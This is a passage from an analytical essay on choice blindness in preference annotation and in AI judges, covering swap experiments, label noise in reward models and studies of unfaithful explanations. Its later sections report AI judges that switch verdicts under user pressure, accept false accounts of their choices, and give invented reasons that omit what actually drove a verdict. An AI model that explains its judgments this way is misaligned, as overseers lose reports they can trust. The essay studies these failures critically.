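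Such a bias could make an overseer more confident even when new evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the evidence favours answer A by 3 to 1, which makes her 75% confident in A, and she picks it. She then reads one argument that favours A by 4 to 1 and another that favours B by 4 to 1. The arguments cancel out, so she should stay at 75%. But if she treats the argument for B as only 2 to 1, her odds become 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or 6 to 1, and her confidence rises to about 86%. People may not show the same bias with written arguments as with moving dots, because reading takes much longer and gives them time to reconsider.

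Discounting evidence that contradicts an earlier verdict can be reasonable. If an annotator has good grounds to be sure that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, a critique that denies it should make her doubt the critic. But those grounds would justify her doubt equally if she had never recorded a verdict.

### When an earlier verdict counts as evidence

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people come to prefer what they chose. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable after giving up an attractive option and relieve the discomfort by valuing the chosen one more. Self-perception theory holds that people learn what they like partly by observing their own choices. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* takes a similar view and argues that people rely on their past choices even when these are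 not valid evidence.

Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception because, in an eye-tracking study, people's pupils did not widen after swaps they had missed, which suggests they felt no conflict. Grassi and colleagues later found that pupils did widen after unreported swaps, which weakens this argument.

If self-perception theory is right, overseers treat their own verdicts as evidence, and sometimes they should. Suppose an annotator's picks are right three times out of four. A month after comparing two answers, she remembers nothing about them and sees only that she picked A. She should be 75% confident that A is better, just as she would be if an equally reliable colleague had picked it.

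Accepting a false record can even be reasonable. Suppose the annotator remembers picking A, but the platform shows B. If she misremembers one choice in 20 and the platform gets one record in 1,000 wrong, the odds are about 50 to 1 that her memory is at fault. Participants in a choice blindness experiment also have no reason to expect a swap, so one who notices a mismatch and blames her own memory may be reasoning well.

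Her earlier verdict should count for less if she still has the evidence it was based on. The pasta annotator who went from 75% to 90% confidence in B had turned odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 by counting her own verdict as well as the evidence behind it. Bayes' rule shows why that step is wrong. Once she has taken the evidence into account, learning that she picked B tells her nothing more about which answer is right:

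P(she picked B | evidence, B is right) = P(she picked B | evidence, A is right)

The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so she should multiply her odds by 1 and remain at 75%.

A colleague's agreement could justify 90% confidence in the annotator's verdict, but only if the colleague is equally reliable, judged the answers without seeing that verdict, and tends to make different mistakes. If both trust whichever answer sounds more confident, their agreement is weaker evidence. A second reading by the annotator has the same weakness, because whatever misled her the first time may well mislead her again.

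Overseers often remember only some of their evidence. An annotator who ran a piece of code last week and saw it crash is right to keep her low score today, even if the code looks fine when she rereads it. If she had only read the code last week, without running it, her old score would give her much less reason to discount what she sees now.

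## Swapped choices and repeated choices in preference annotation

An annotator who has forgotten why she chose a response can rely only on the record of her choice. Wu adapted the card trick to pairs of AI responses to test whether annotators notice when that record is wrong.

### Twenty pairs and four swaps

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each person read 20 short conversations, each with two possible AI responses side by side, and clicked on the one they thought was better. The conversations came from HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Anthropic released with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Wu kept only responses of 50 to 500 characters.

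After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed a single response, told the annotator she had selected it, and asked her why. Four of the ten pages showed the response she had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other response, so she could only rely on memory to check whether she had chosen the one shown. The website blocked pasting and did not accept answers that were too short or repetitive.

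Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Two AI raters coded the written reasons separately and agreed on every one. They counted a swap as detected only if the annotator explicitly wrote that this was not the response she had selected. Complaints about its quality did not count. Johansson and colleagues used a less strict test for faces, counting any sign that something had gone wrong. Nine annotators who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Including the 11 who had objected at least once, 20 annotators (40%) showed some awareness of the swaps.

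The other 39 of the 50 annotators let all four of their swaps pass. If each swap had the same 9% chance of detection, regardless of who was looking at it, the share of annotators who caught at least one would be:

1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 31%

That would be about 16 people, but only 11 (22%) caught any. By chance, 18 detections would fall among so few people less than once in a thousand times. The 9% therefore averages most annotators, who caught nothing, with the 11 who caught 18 of their 44 swaps (41%). Those 11 may have been more careful readers, or catching one swap may have made them more alert to later ones, as Taya and colleagues found with faces. Either way, Wu's confidence interval for missed swaps (86% to 94%) is too narrow, because it treats the 200 swaps as independent.

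### What annotators wrote about the wrong response

Wu also had AI raters work out which of the two responses each written reason described, and then checked their classifications by hand.

| Category | Swaps | What the annotator wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | That this was not the response she had selected |
| Recalled | 69 (34.5%) | Reasons that matched the response she had selected |
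| Accepted | 42 (21%) | Reasons that matched the response she had rejected |
| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Vague praise that could apply to either, such as "Good response. I like it" |

In one accepted case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The annotator chose a response that explained the connection with Venus. The next page showed the other response, which stated that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this information as specific and accurate.

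Only the 42 accepted cases are clear signs of confabulation, and even some of those annotators may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Wu interprets the recalled cases as a kind of implicit detection, in which people remember their choice without realising that the page contradicts it. But an annotator who expects to see her own choice might barely glance at the page and write her reasons from memory. She would then have missed the swap because she did not read the response, and her reasons might be true. The generic answers could come from implicit detection, from this kind of inattention, or from confabulation.

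Annotators did not object to 91% of swaps, but they demonstrably defended the wrong response after only 21%. A developer would still struggle to pick out the bad explanations, because those written after a missed swap were about the same length as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Many pairs may have had no obvious winner, or many participants may not have read them closely. Either would make a swap easy to miss, so specialists comparing a correct proof with a wrong one might catch far more than 9% of swaps.

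### Which training data would change

Wu argues that annotators who miss a swap, or notice it and stay silent, corrupt the training signal, because annotation platforms collect only their choices. But the annotators in this experiment made their choices before the swap, and nothing they wrote on the next page changed those choices, so no labels were corrupted. The experiment does show that annotators are poor at checking a record of their choices.

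Wu acknowledges that standard annotation collects no written reasons and that professional platforms often keep both responses on screen. Choice blindness poses little risk when a developer uses only the annotator's first click, but more when the training data also includes something the annotator does afterwards.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. The annotators explained 44% of their choices, and the paper suggests that developers could use such explanations directly in training. If a faulty page showed an annotator the response she had rejected as if she had chosen it, her label would favour one response, but she might explain why the other was better.

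Annotators' explanations can also determine whose labels are kept. The Community Alignment project had auditors grade samples of the explanations and removed annotators who repeatedly wrote poor ones. A display fault could make a careful annotator look careless, because her explanation would not fit her choice, and the project might then lose her correct labels too.

A confirmation screen could do more harm if the platform saves whichever response the annotator confirms. If the screen shows the wrong response and she clicks "yes", the platform replaces her correct label with a false one. Something similar could happen when annotators edit their preferred response, as Meta's did for Llama 3. An annotator might be given the response she had rejected and edit that one, and the edited version would then be ranked highest.

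Storage errors are different because they occur after the annotator has finished, when a program mixes up A and B. She can't notice the error unless someone shows her the record. Choice blindness matters here only because she might miss the error even then.

In all these cases, choice blindness affects how many errors go uncorrected but not how many occur. If a confirmation screen showed the wrong response once in 1,000 times and annotators missed 91% of these errors, only 0.09% of the labels would flip. The screen would have to be wrong about 18% of the time to flip 16% of the labels, and a developer would probably notice a fault that common.

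### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu's second experiment involved no annotators. A program randomly switched the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a response's lead in score into the probability that annotators prefer it, shows what to expect. If annotators really prefer A with probability p, and a fraction f of the labels then flip at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes:

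(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose annotators prefer A 80% of the time.

- With 10% flips, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels favour A.
- With 30% flips, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them do.

To match these shares, the reward model must score A above B by 1.39 points with clean labels, 1.05 points with 10% flips and 0.49 points with 30% flips. At 30% flips, A's lead is about a third of what it was with clean labels, but A still scores higher. If there are enough labels for chance to even out, random flips give B the majority only when they affect more than half the labels.

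Wu's results follow this pattern. The reward margin, which is the average lead of the chosen response's score over the rejected one's, fell by half when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher, changed little at first. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

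The larger model was more robust to flipped labels than the formula predicts. A model that matched the recorded shares exactly would lose at least half its margin with 25% of labels flipped. Real models train on each pair only briefly and do not fit the labels exactly, so neither 16% nor 33% should be read as a general threshold.

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair when 10% of labels are flipped but less so at 30%. With clean labels, the smaller model was right about 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

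A smaller margin is not necessarily harmful. If every margin shrank in the same proportion, the model would still rank all responses in the same order, and a developer could restore the margins by scaling up the scores. Flipped labels do damage by changing that order. The smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels when 10% of labels were flipped, and 20% when 30% were flipped. Some of this disagreement would probably occur between two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points. The models also favoured longer responses more strongly, with the correlation between length and score rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

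The effect also depends on which labels are flipped. Wu ran two more tests, flipping 30% of the labels either on the pairs with the clearest winners or on the closest calls. Flipping the clear pairs left most of the reward signal intact, while flipping the close calls nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, since a false label on an obvious pair should contradict the other labels more strongly. Wu thinks reward models learn disproportionately from close calls.

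If that is right, choice blindness could do more damage than random flips, because people should miss more swaps when they have little preference between the options. Wu's direct evidence for this pattern comes from a separate test of fifteen AI judges, not from the annotators, but the pattern fits the moral survey by Hall and colleagues, in which people caught more reversals of their firmer opinions.

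To test whether worse reward models lead to worse responses, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to select from up to 64 of them, and graded the selected responses with the reward model trained on clean labels. Selection by the clean model raised the grade by 0.335 points over a random response. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

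Every corrupted model gave its winners higher scores as N increased, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. Any scoring system would produce this, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. The clean model is also an imperfect grader, so a corrupted model's distance from it only approximates how far that model has moved from what people want. Wu did not train a language model with the corrupted scores, so we don't know how much harm the flips would do in full training.

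Wu chose the flip rates in this experiment, so they don't estimate how often annotators' labels are wrong. No labels were flipped in the study of annotators. The 91% is the share of Wu's swaps that annotators missed, so it can't be used as f in the formula.

### Choosing again without a swap

Labels can be unreliable even if every choice is recorded correctly. Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels were already noise. The true figure could be higher. If each pair had one right answer and both groups made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about 24% of the time. But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

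Asking the same person twice avoids that problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices between AI responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called a response only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left those comparisons out of later tests.

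This is what one would expect if annotators independently picked A 80% of the time on each occasion, since they would choose the same response twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. However, the sample is small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 57% and 77%.

People's preferences can also change with the format of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge pairs of responses from Anthropic's data in two ways. On one occasion the students chose between the responses or declared a tie, and on another they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their choice 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing between the same responses (59%). The ratings and the choice favoured opposite responses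 about 12% of the time, and in the remaining cases only one of them was a tie.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency because it treats choices as probabilistic. If an annotator picks A on four days out of five, the reward model should learn that she moderately prefers A, and no label needs correcting. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept this for weak preferences. They object that some annotators have no preference at all, while others respond to wording that the reward model should ignore, and the formula cannot distinguish these cases.

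Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to AI models and scored the responses. Some people scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 such repeats and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. But they had selected only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases do not show how common such inconsistency is.

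They also compared the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts. In PRISM, 20% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. The figure was 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The PluriHarms figure is inflated because in 392 of the pairs, one prompt really was more harmful than the other. Among the 281 pairs with the same meaning, 17% received scores more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

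The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not remove this difference. Part of it may be an artefact, because someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models, and they point out that most preference datasets contain no repeated items for checking consistency.

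These findings suggest that annotators may miss some swaps because they might have chosen the other response on another day, and so have little reason to be surprised when the page shows it as their choice. If so, annotators should miss more swaps on pairs where their choices change between sessions. Nobody seems to have tested the same annotators with both swapped and repeated choices, and Wu lists repeated choices as a subject for future work.

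### When the chosen response stays in the conversation

A doubtful choice between two isolated responses affects one label, but in a conversation it can also affect later labels, because the annotator's next message and the model's next replies depend on the response she chose. This path dependence can occur without a swapped choice or a failure of memory.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had workers continue the conversation from whichever response they chose, and let them indicate how strong their preference was. In *TRAIN AN AI ASSISTANT TO BE HELPFUL AND HONEST*, instructions for this kind of task posted on GitHub, jareddk tells workers who are unsure to click a smaller A or B button. Bai and colleagues left comparisons with the weakest preferences out of their dataset, but the conversation had already continued from the chosen response. A nearly random choice could therefore be excluded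 from the dataset and still affect later comparisons in the same conversation.

Newer datasets keep much of this design. In Community Alignment, annotators choose among four responses at each of two to four turns. They write every prompt after the first and are asked to keep their prompts related. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that when developers collect a preference at every turn, the conversation traditionally continues with the chosen answer. PRISM gives the first choice even more influence. Its opening responses come from 21 different models, but all later responses in a conversation come from whichever model the annotator preferred in the first turn. An annotator who makes that choice on a whim never sees how the other models would have continued.

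An earlier choice can influence a later one through the text of the conversation or through the annotator's commitment to what she chose. The text can influence her when, for example, a reply that builds on the wrong pasta explanation looks more coherent than a correct one. The reward model's input also includes the earlier turns, so the model can at least learn how a good reply depends on them. Commitment influences her if she favours a reply because it agrees with something she chose. The input doesn't show who chose the earlier response, so the model would learn her bias as though it were a fact about good replies, and pass it on to a system whose users had made no such choice.

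The resulting errors could be hard to spot in an average error rate. Suppose an annotator gets the first of four comparisons in a conversation wrong 20% of the time. She gets each later comparison wrong 20% of the time if she got the first one right, and 40% of the time if she got it wrong. Her average error rate is then 23%, compared with 20% if her first choice had no effect on the later ones. But the chance that she gets all four wrong rises from 0.16% to 1.28%, eight times as high. Developers who split a conversation into separate training examples, as Lambert describes, would then treat four related mistakes as independent evidence.

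No published study appears to have measured how much an annotator's earlier choices influence her later ones in such conversations. Bai and colleagues report that their reward models predicted choices slightly better in the first turn than in later ones, where accuracy was nearly constant. This is weak evidence about commitment, because a reward model can learn to predict biased choices as well as unbiased ones.

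The nearest evidence comes from annotators who judge unrelated texts one after another. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. One reported tending to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts. Other researchers have found order effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. But the Estonian annotator's scores moved away from the earlier judgements, whereas commitment to those judgements would pull later scores closer to them. The annotators also hadn't chosen any of the texts in the sequence.

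In a direct test, one annotator would choose the replies as she went through a conversation, and a second annotator would then read the same conversation without having chosen any of it. Both would pick between the same two replies at each later turn. If the first annotator preferred replies that agreed with her earlier picks more often than the second did, the text alone could not explain the difference, since both had read it, but having written the prompts might. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since she may reward a model for agreeing with her. To separate the effect of writing the prompts from the effect of choosing the replies, a third annotator could write the prompts while a program chose the earlier replies at random.

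## AI judges asked to explain verdicts they did not reach

An annotator asked to justify a response she did not choose has only her memory to check it against. An AI judge given a false account of its choice can usually check it against its first answer, which is still in the context window. There is much weaker evidence that the judge can tell why it made that choice.

### Fifteen models and a calm false statement

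Wu showed fifteen language models 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and asked each model to pick the better response and explain its choice. The models came from eight companies and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. All fifteen came out before 2026. A second message then followed in the same session, in one of three versions:

- In the misattribution condition, it calmly named the response the model had rejected ("Great, so you preferred Response A").
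- In the control condition, it used the same wording but named the right response.
- In the pressure condition, it named the right response, but added that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider.

The control separates the effect of the false statement from the effect of asking again, although Wu reports no figures for it in the text. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under pressure, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. That median excludes DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, because a coding error had mixed the pressure with the false statement for those two models.

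In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the false statement 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, it had chosen B and dismissed A as unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu asked why A was stronger, the model wrote that A was focused, clear and relevant, and that B was confusing. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

Wu's annotators missed 91% of swaps, but they had no record of their choices to consult, so comparing them with the nine careful models does not show that AI judges know their own choices better than people do. A model that accepts the false statement may also have noticed that it was false. It might read the question as a request to make the case for A, and Wu's classification of the replies cannot distinguish that from choice blindness.

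Switching under pressure is not always sycophancy, because many HH-RLHF pairs have no clear winner, and a user who says that A is much better has supplied some evidence about which response users like. Still, the user's message contained no argument, and if a judge switches nine times out of ten, its verdict adds very little information beyond the last opinion it was given.

Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the response the original human annotator rejected. A model can disagree with the annotator and still strongly prefer its choice, so this is poor evidence that verdicts are easiest to swap when the model's preference is slight.

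### Checking a transcript and remembering a reason

In another condition, Wu limited the first answer to a label, without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often and one less often, while six still caught nearly every false statement.

Wu concludes that some models check the statement against the text they wrote, while others reread the responses. The second claim doesn't follow. The label "B" in the transcript is enough to contradict "you preferred A", so a model could catch every false statement without rereading either response. DeepSeek-R1 also had that label in its context, but it accepted the false statement about half the time. Perhaps a written paragraph in favour of B is harder to dismiss than the label alone.

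DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Wu removed that chain of thought, so in the label-only condition the model had no written record of its original reasons. When asked to explain, it could only compare the responses again and describe what now seemed to favour one of them.

Even a full transcript contains only what the judge wrote, not the activations (the numerical activity inside the network) that produced the verdict. Suppose an AI judge picks the wrong pasta answer because that answer is longer, but writes that it picked it for its clear explanation. If someone later claims that the judge chose the other answer, it can correct them and quote its stated reason word for word. The judge would pass Wu's test perfectly even though its stated reason was false.

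### When the transcript is false as well

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the record itself, whereas Wu's false statement had left the true record in place. They asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option as though the model had written it, a technique called prefilling.

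In the version closest to misattribution, the conversation contained a complete false answer, with reasons, presented as the model's own, and the user then asked for a final choice. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether anyone had tampered with its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, flagged only about 9% of these false answers. It flagged up to 35% when the inserted text was the opening of its reply or part of its reasoning, and it never flagged text it had actually written.

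When a false earlier answer was inserted into the conversation, Opus 4.5's final choice matched it about two thirds of the time. In the remaining third, the model returned to its usual preference, mostly without saying that anything was wrong. Returning to that preference does not show that the model noticed the insertion, because it may have answered the question again and got the same result.

Wang and colleagues found that the Claude models were much more likely to flag the inserted text when another model had reworded it, but the rewording made almost no difference to whether they went back to their own preference. That depended on whether the text argued against the preference. So an AI judge may recognise a false record by its style, and a forger who imitates the judge's style well would remove much of that clue.

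The detection rates are probably lower than the model could achieve. The researchers required an immediate answer of two or three words, and with stronger prompting Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the tampered reasoning. But four of the eight models in the experiment, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, almost never flagged anything when asked the standard question.

A separate test replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations, some of them from HH-RLHF. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, did best, rating the replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But models almost never objected when the researchers just asked them to continue the conversation, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Similarly, an AI judge working through a long session isn't prompted to consider tampering unless someone asks about it.

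### Planting an intention

An outsider could also use style and preference as clues. The Anthropic paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models up to Opus 4.1 can also consult their own earlier activations.

The experimenters showed models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When then asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. They could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" was an unlikely reply, without access to what they had been about to say.

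To rule this out, the experimenters repeated the conversation with exactly the same text, but added a pattern of activity that represents bread to the model's activations from before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as intentional, and made up an explanation of why it had come to mind. In one case it confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the bread case, it began to explain, recognised that the explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

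Adding the same pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. The model is therefore unlikely to have accepted the word merely because the concept of bread was active when it answered. It seems to have compared the word with a record of what it had been about to say, which the experimenters had falsified by adding the pattern earlier.

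This is the closest thing to a memory of one's own choice in any of these experiments, and it goes beyond the text matching that Wu describes, but it is narrow. Lindsey suggests that a simple circuit may check how likely a word was given the model's preceding activity, without general access to the model's reasons. In a companion experiment, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best settings. Choosing a word also takes one step, whereas an AI judge may compare two long answers on several points. Even if the judge keeps a trace of choosing "B", that trace may not include the reason, such as B being longer.

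### Reasons that leave out the cause

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a biased prompt could change a model's answer without the model's written reasoning mentioning the bias. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that even when prompts were not deliberately biased, models corrected errors in their reasoning without saying so, so the written steps were not the ones that led to the answer.

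Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the method to AI judges. They attached an invented label to each of two responses, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels without changing the responses. A judge that ignores the labels should give the same verdict both times, and a judge that uses them could at least mention them in its explanation.

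On factual questions, GPT-4o chose a response 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing and also never mentioned the date. Both are 2024 models. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, shifted by 32 points on factual questions and mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations. On creative writing, it shifted by 29 points but mentioned the date in only 5% of its explanations.

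If the date label decided about 30% of the verdicts, accurate explanations would mention it in only about 30% of cases, but zero is still far too few. As in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, comparing totals doesn't show which explanations were false. An explanation that praises a response's clarity may be true but incomplete.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause directly in the model's reasoning. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which included Einstein over 99% of the time. Then they inserted a thought telling the model to leave him out, either for a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or for a hateful one. When they asked why Einstein was missing, the models gave the planted reason at these rates:

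| Model | Mild reason | Hateful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the judges did not report the hateful reason, they usually made up a respectable one, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. Qwen3-235B usually reported the planted reason when it was respectable, which suggests that it was able to do so. Its low rate of reporting the hateful reason therefore looks more like reluctance to repeat it than inability to find it.

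The rates may somewhat understate the models' candour. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question after every altered run, but DeepSeek-R1 had kept the expected item on 26% to 44% of its lists, so some of its replies had no omission to explain. The models were also making lists rather than judging. The finding that still applies to AI judges is that a model can have the cause of its answer written in its own reasoning and still give a different cause when asked.

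### Keeping the verdict fixed and changing the label

An explanation can also change when the verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) looked for this in five small open-weight judges from 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In most of the experiments, each judge compared two summaries that one language model had written to mean the same thing, so neither should have won. The judge saw the pair without labels, with labels naming the source of each summary, with those labels reversed, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. Finally, it judged the pair with reversed labels and was then shown the true ones.

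To measure whether verdicts follow the labels, Tapwal and colleagues compare each labelled condition with the unlabelled one:

anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

F is the rise in verdicts for the summary the label favours, O is the rise for the other summary, and T is the rise in ties. A fall counts as zero. All five judges scored the maximum of 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with reversed labels.

A judge can get the maximum score after a very small shift, because the measure ignores the shift's size. If a judge picks the favoured summary 50% of the time without labels and 52% with them, and ties do not increase, its score is 2 / (2 + 0 + 0) = 1. It is also unclear whether the judges followed what the labels said, even though scores were near 0 for reversed labels. A judge that leaned towards the first summary whenever it saw labels, regardless of what they said, would score 1 with true labels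 and 0 with reversed ones.

To analyse the explanations, the researchers kept only the pairs for which the labels had not changed the verdict. A program then turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and checked whether the explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label, compared with 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three models.

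Only a comparison with explanations written without labels could show that 43% is high. Barring an exact tie, every explanation is closer to one description or the other, so explanations unrelated to the labels might be closer to the favoured description half the time.

All five judges scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on a second measure, which rates how much the wording changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the published formula, two unrelated explanations would score about 0.5, so these scores would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts were less alike than unrelated ones, which is implausible. In the tests with padded summaries, the same measure gave a plausible 0.14 to 0.18 under the ordinary prompt.

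When AI judges compared two summaries, adding redundant text to one moved 4% to 11% of their verdicts towards it, and 30% to 55% of the explanations then used language that matched the padding, for example by treating length as detail. In another test, the judges saw reversed labels and changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after learning the true ones. But the two summaries were equivalent, so the judges had little reason to stay with either, and being told the labels were wrong may itself have prompted them to switch.

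The researchers acknowledge that they tested only summaries and calculated no confidence intervals. Their study offers a useful way to detect rationalisation, because if an irrelevant label changes the explanation but not the verdict, the explanation cannot be a plain report of what decided the verdict. The study does not establish how often AI judges rationalise, and certainly not for the much larger models of late 2026.

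### What a reader can learn from the explanation

Suppose an AI judge is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), and a developer reads its explanations to decide which verdicts to trust. If the judge writes a convincing explanation for 90% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation triples the odds to 12 to 1, and the developer can be 92% confident in that verdict. If it writes equally convincing explanations for right and wrong verdicts, she learns nothing from them and should stay 80% confident. The danger is that she trusts explanations in the second case as much as in the first, and accepts errors that she would have checked if the judge had given no reasons.

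A fabricated reason can still be useful if she treats it as an argument. When the judge writes that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, she can look that up, and it supports answer A whether or not it influenced the verdict. But she cannot use the explanation to find out what influences the judge's verdicts. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that audits based on stated reasons would miss most of the bias they found. Swapping the labels exposed that bias without relying on the judge's explanations.

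An AI judge that is asked about the evidence again later may describe it more accurately than its verdict did. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave AI judges factual claims with evidence on both sides, and offered "conflicting" as one of the possible verdicts. Four judges declared 21% to 48% of these claims supported or refuted. Xu then asked in a fresh context whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where their verdicts had ignored it, but reported a conflict in less than 12% of the claims where a one-sided verdict was correct. Someone who read only the later answer would wrongly infer that the judge's verdict had reflected the conflict.

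*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows, with models from late 2026, that checking that a reason is true is not enough either. The models explained denials made by fixed rules, so the real reasons were known exactly. In one case, the rules denied a family public housing because its assets were too high and because it owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be turned down again.

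When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, AI judges passed nearly every explanation of this kind. A strong judge did spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The best models also made the mistake less often. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and the three other leading models in the test named enough of the reasons in 92% to 99% of the denials that had several. However, these models were explaining a rule they could read, and a model explaining its own verdict has no such rule to read.

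The same gap can appear when an AI judge rejects an answer and cites one real flaw but not the others. A developer can confirm that the criticism is fair and still not know whether the judge would accept the answer if she fixed that flaw.

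## AI judges that can see their own earlier verdict

An AI judge with its first answer in the context window can usually tell which option it picked, but seeing that answer may also make the judge less likely to change it. To test this, an experimenter has to compare a judge that sees its first answer with one that gave the same answer but can no longer see it. This comparison is impossible with people, but with a language model it only requires deleting the line of text that contains the answer.

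### An answer the model can forget

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and had four steps:

1. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded its answer and the probability it gave to each option.
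2. They repeated the question in a new prompt, followed by either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place.
3. They told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they hid that model's answer too. The second model did not exist, so they could make its advice whatever they liked.
4. The model gave its final answer.

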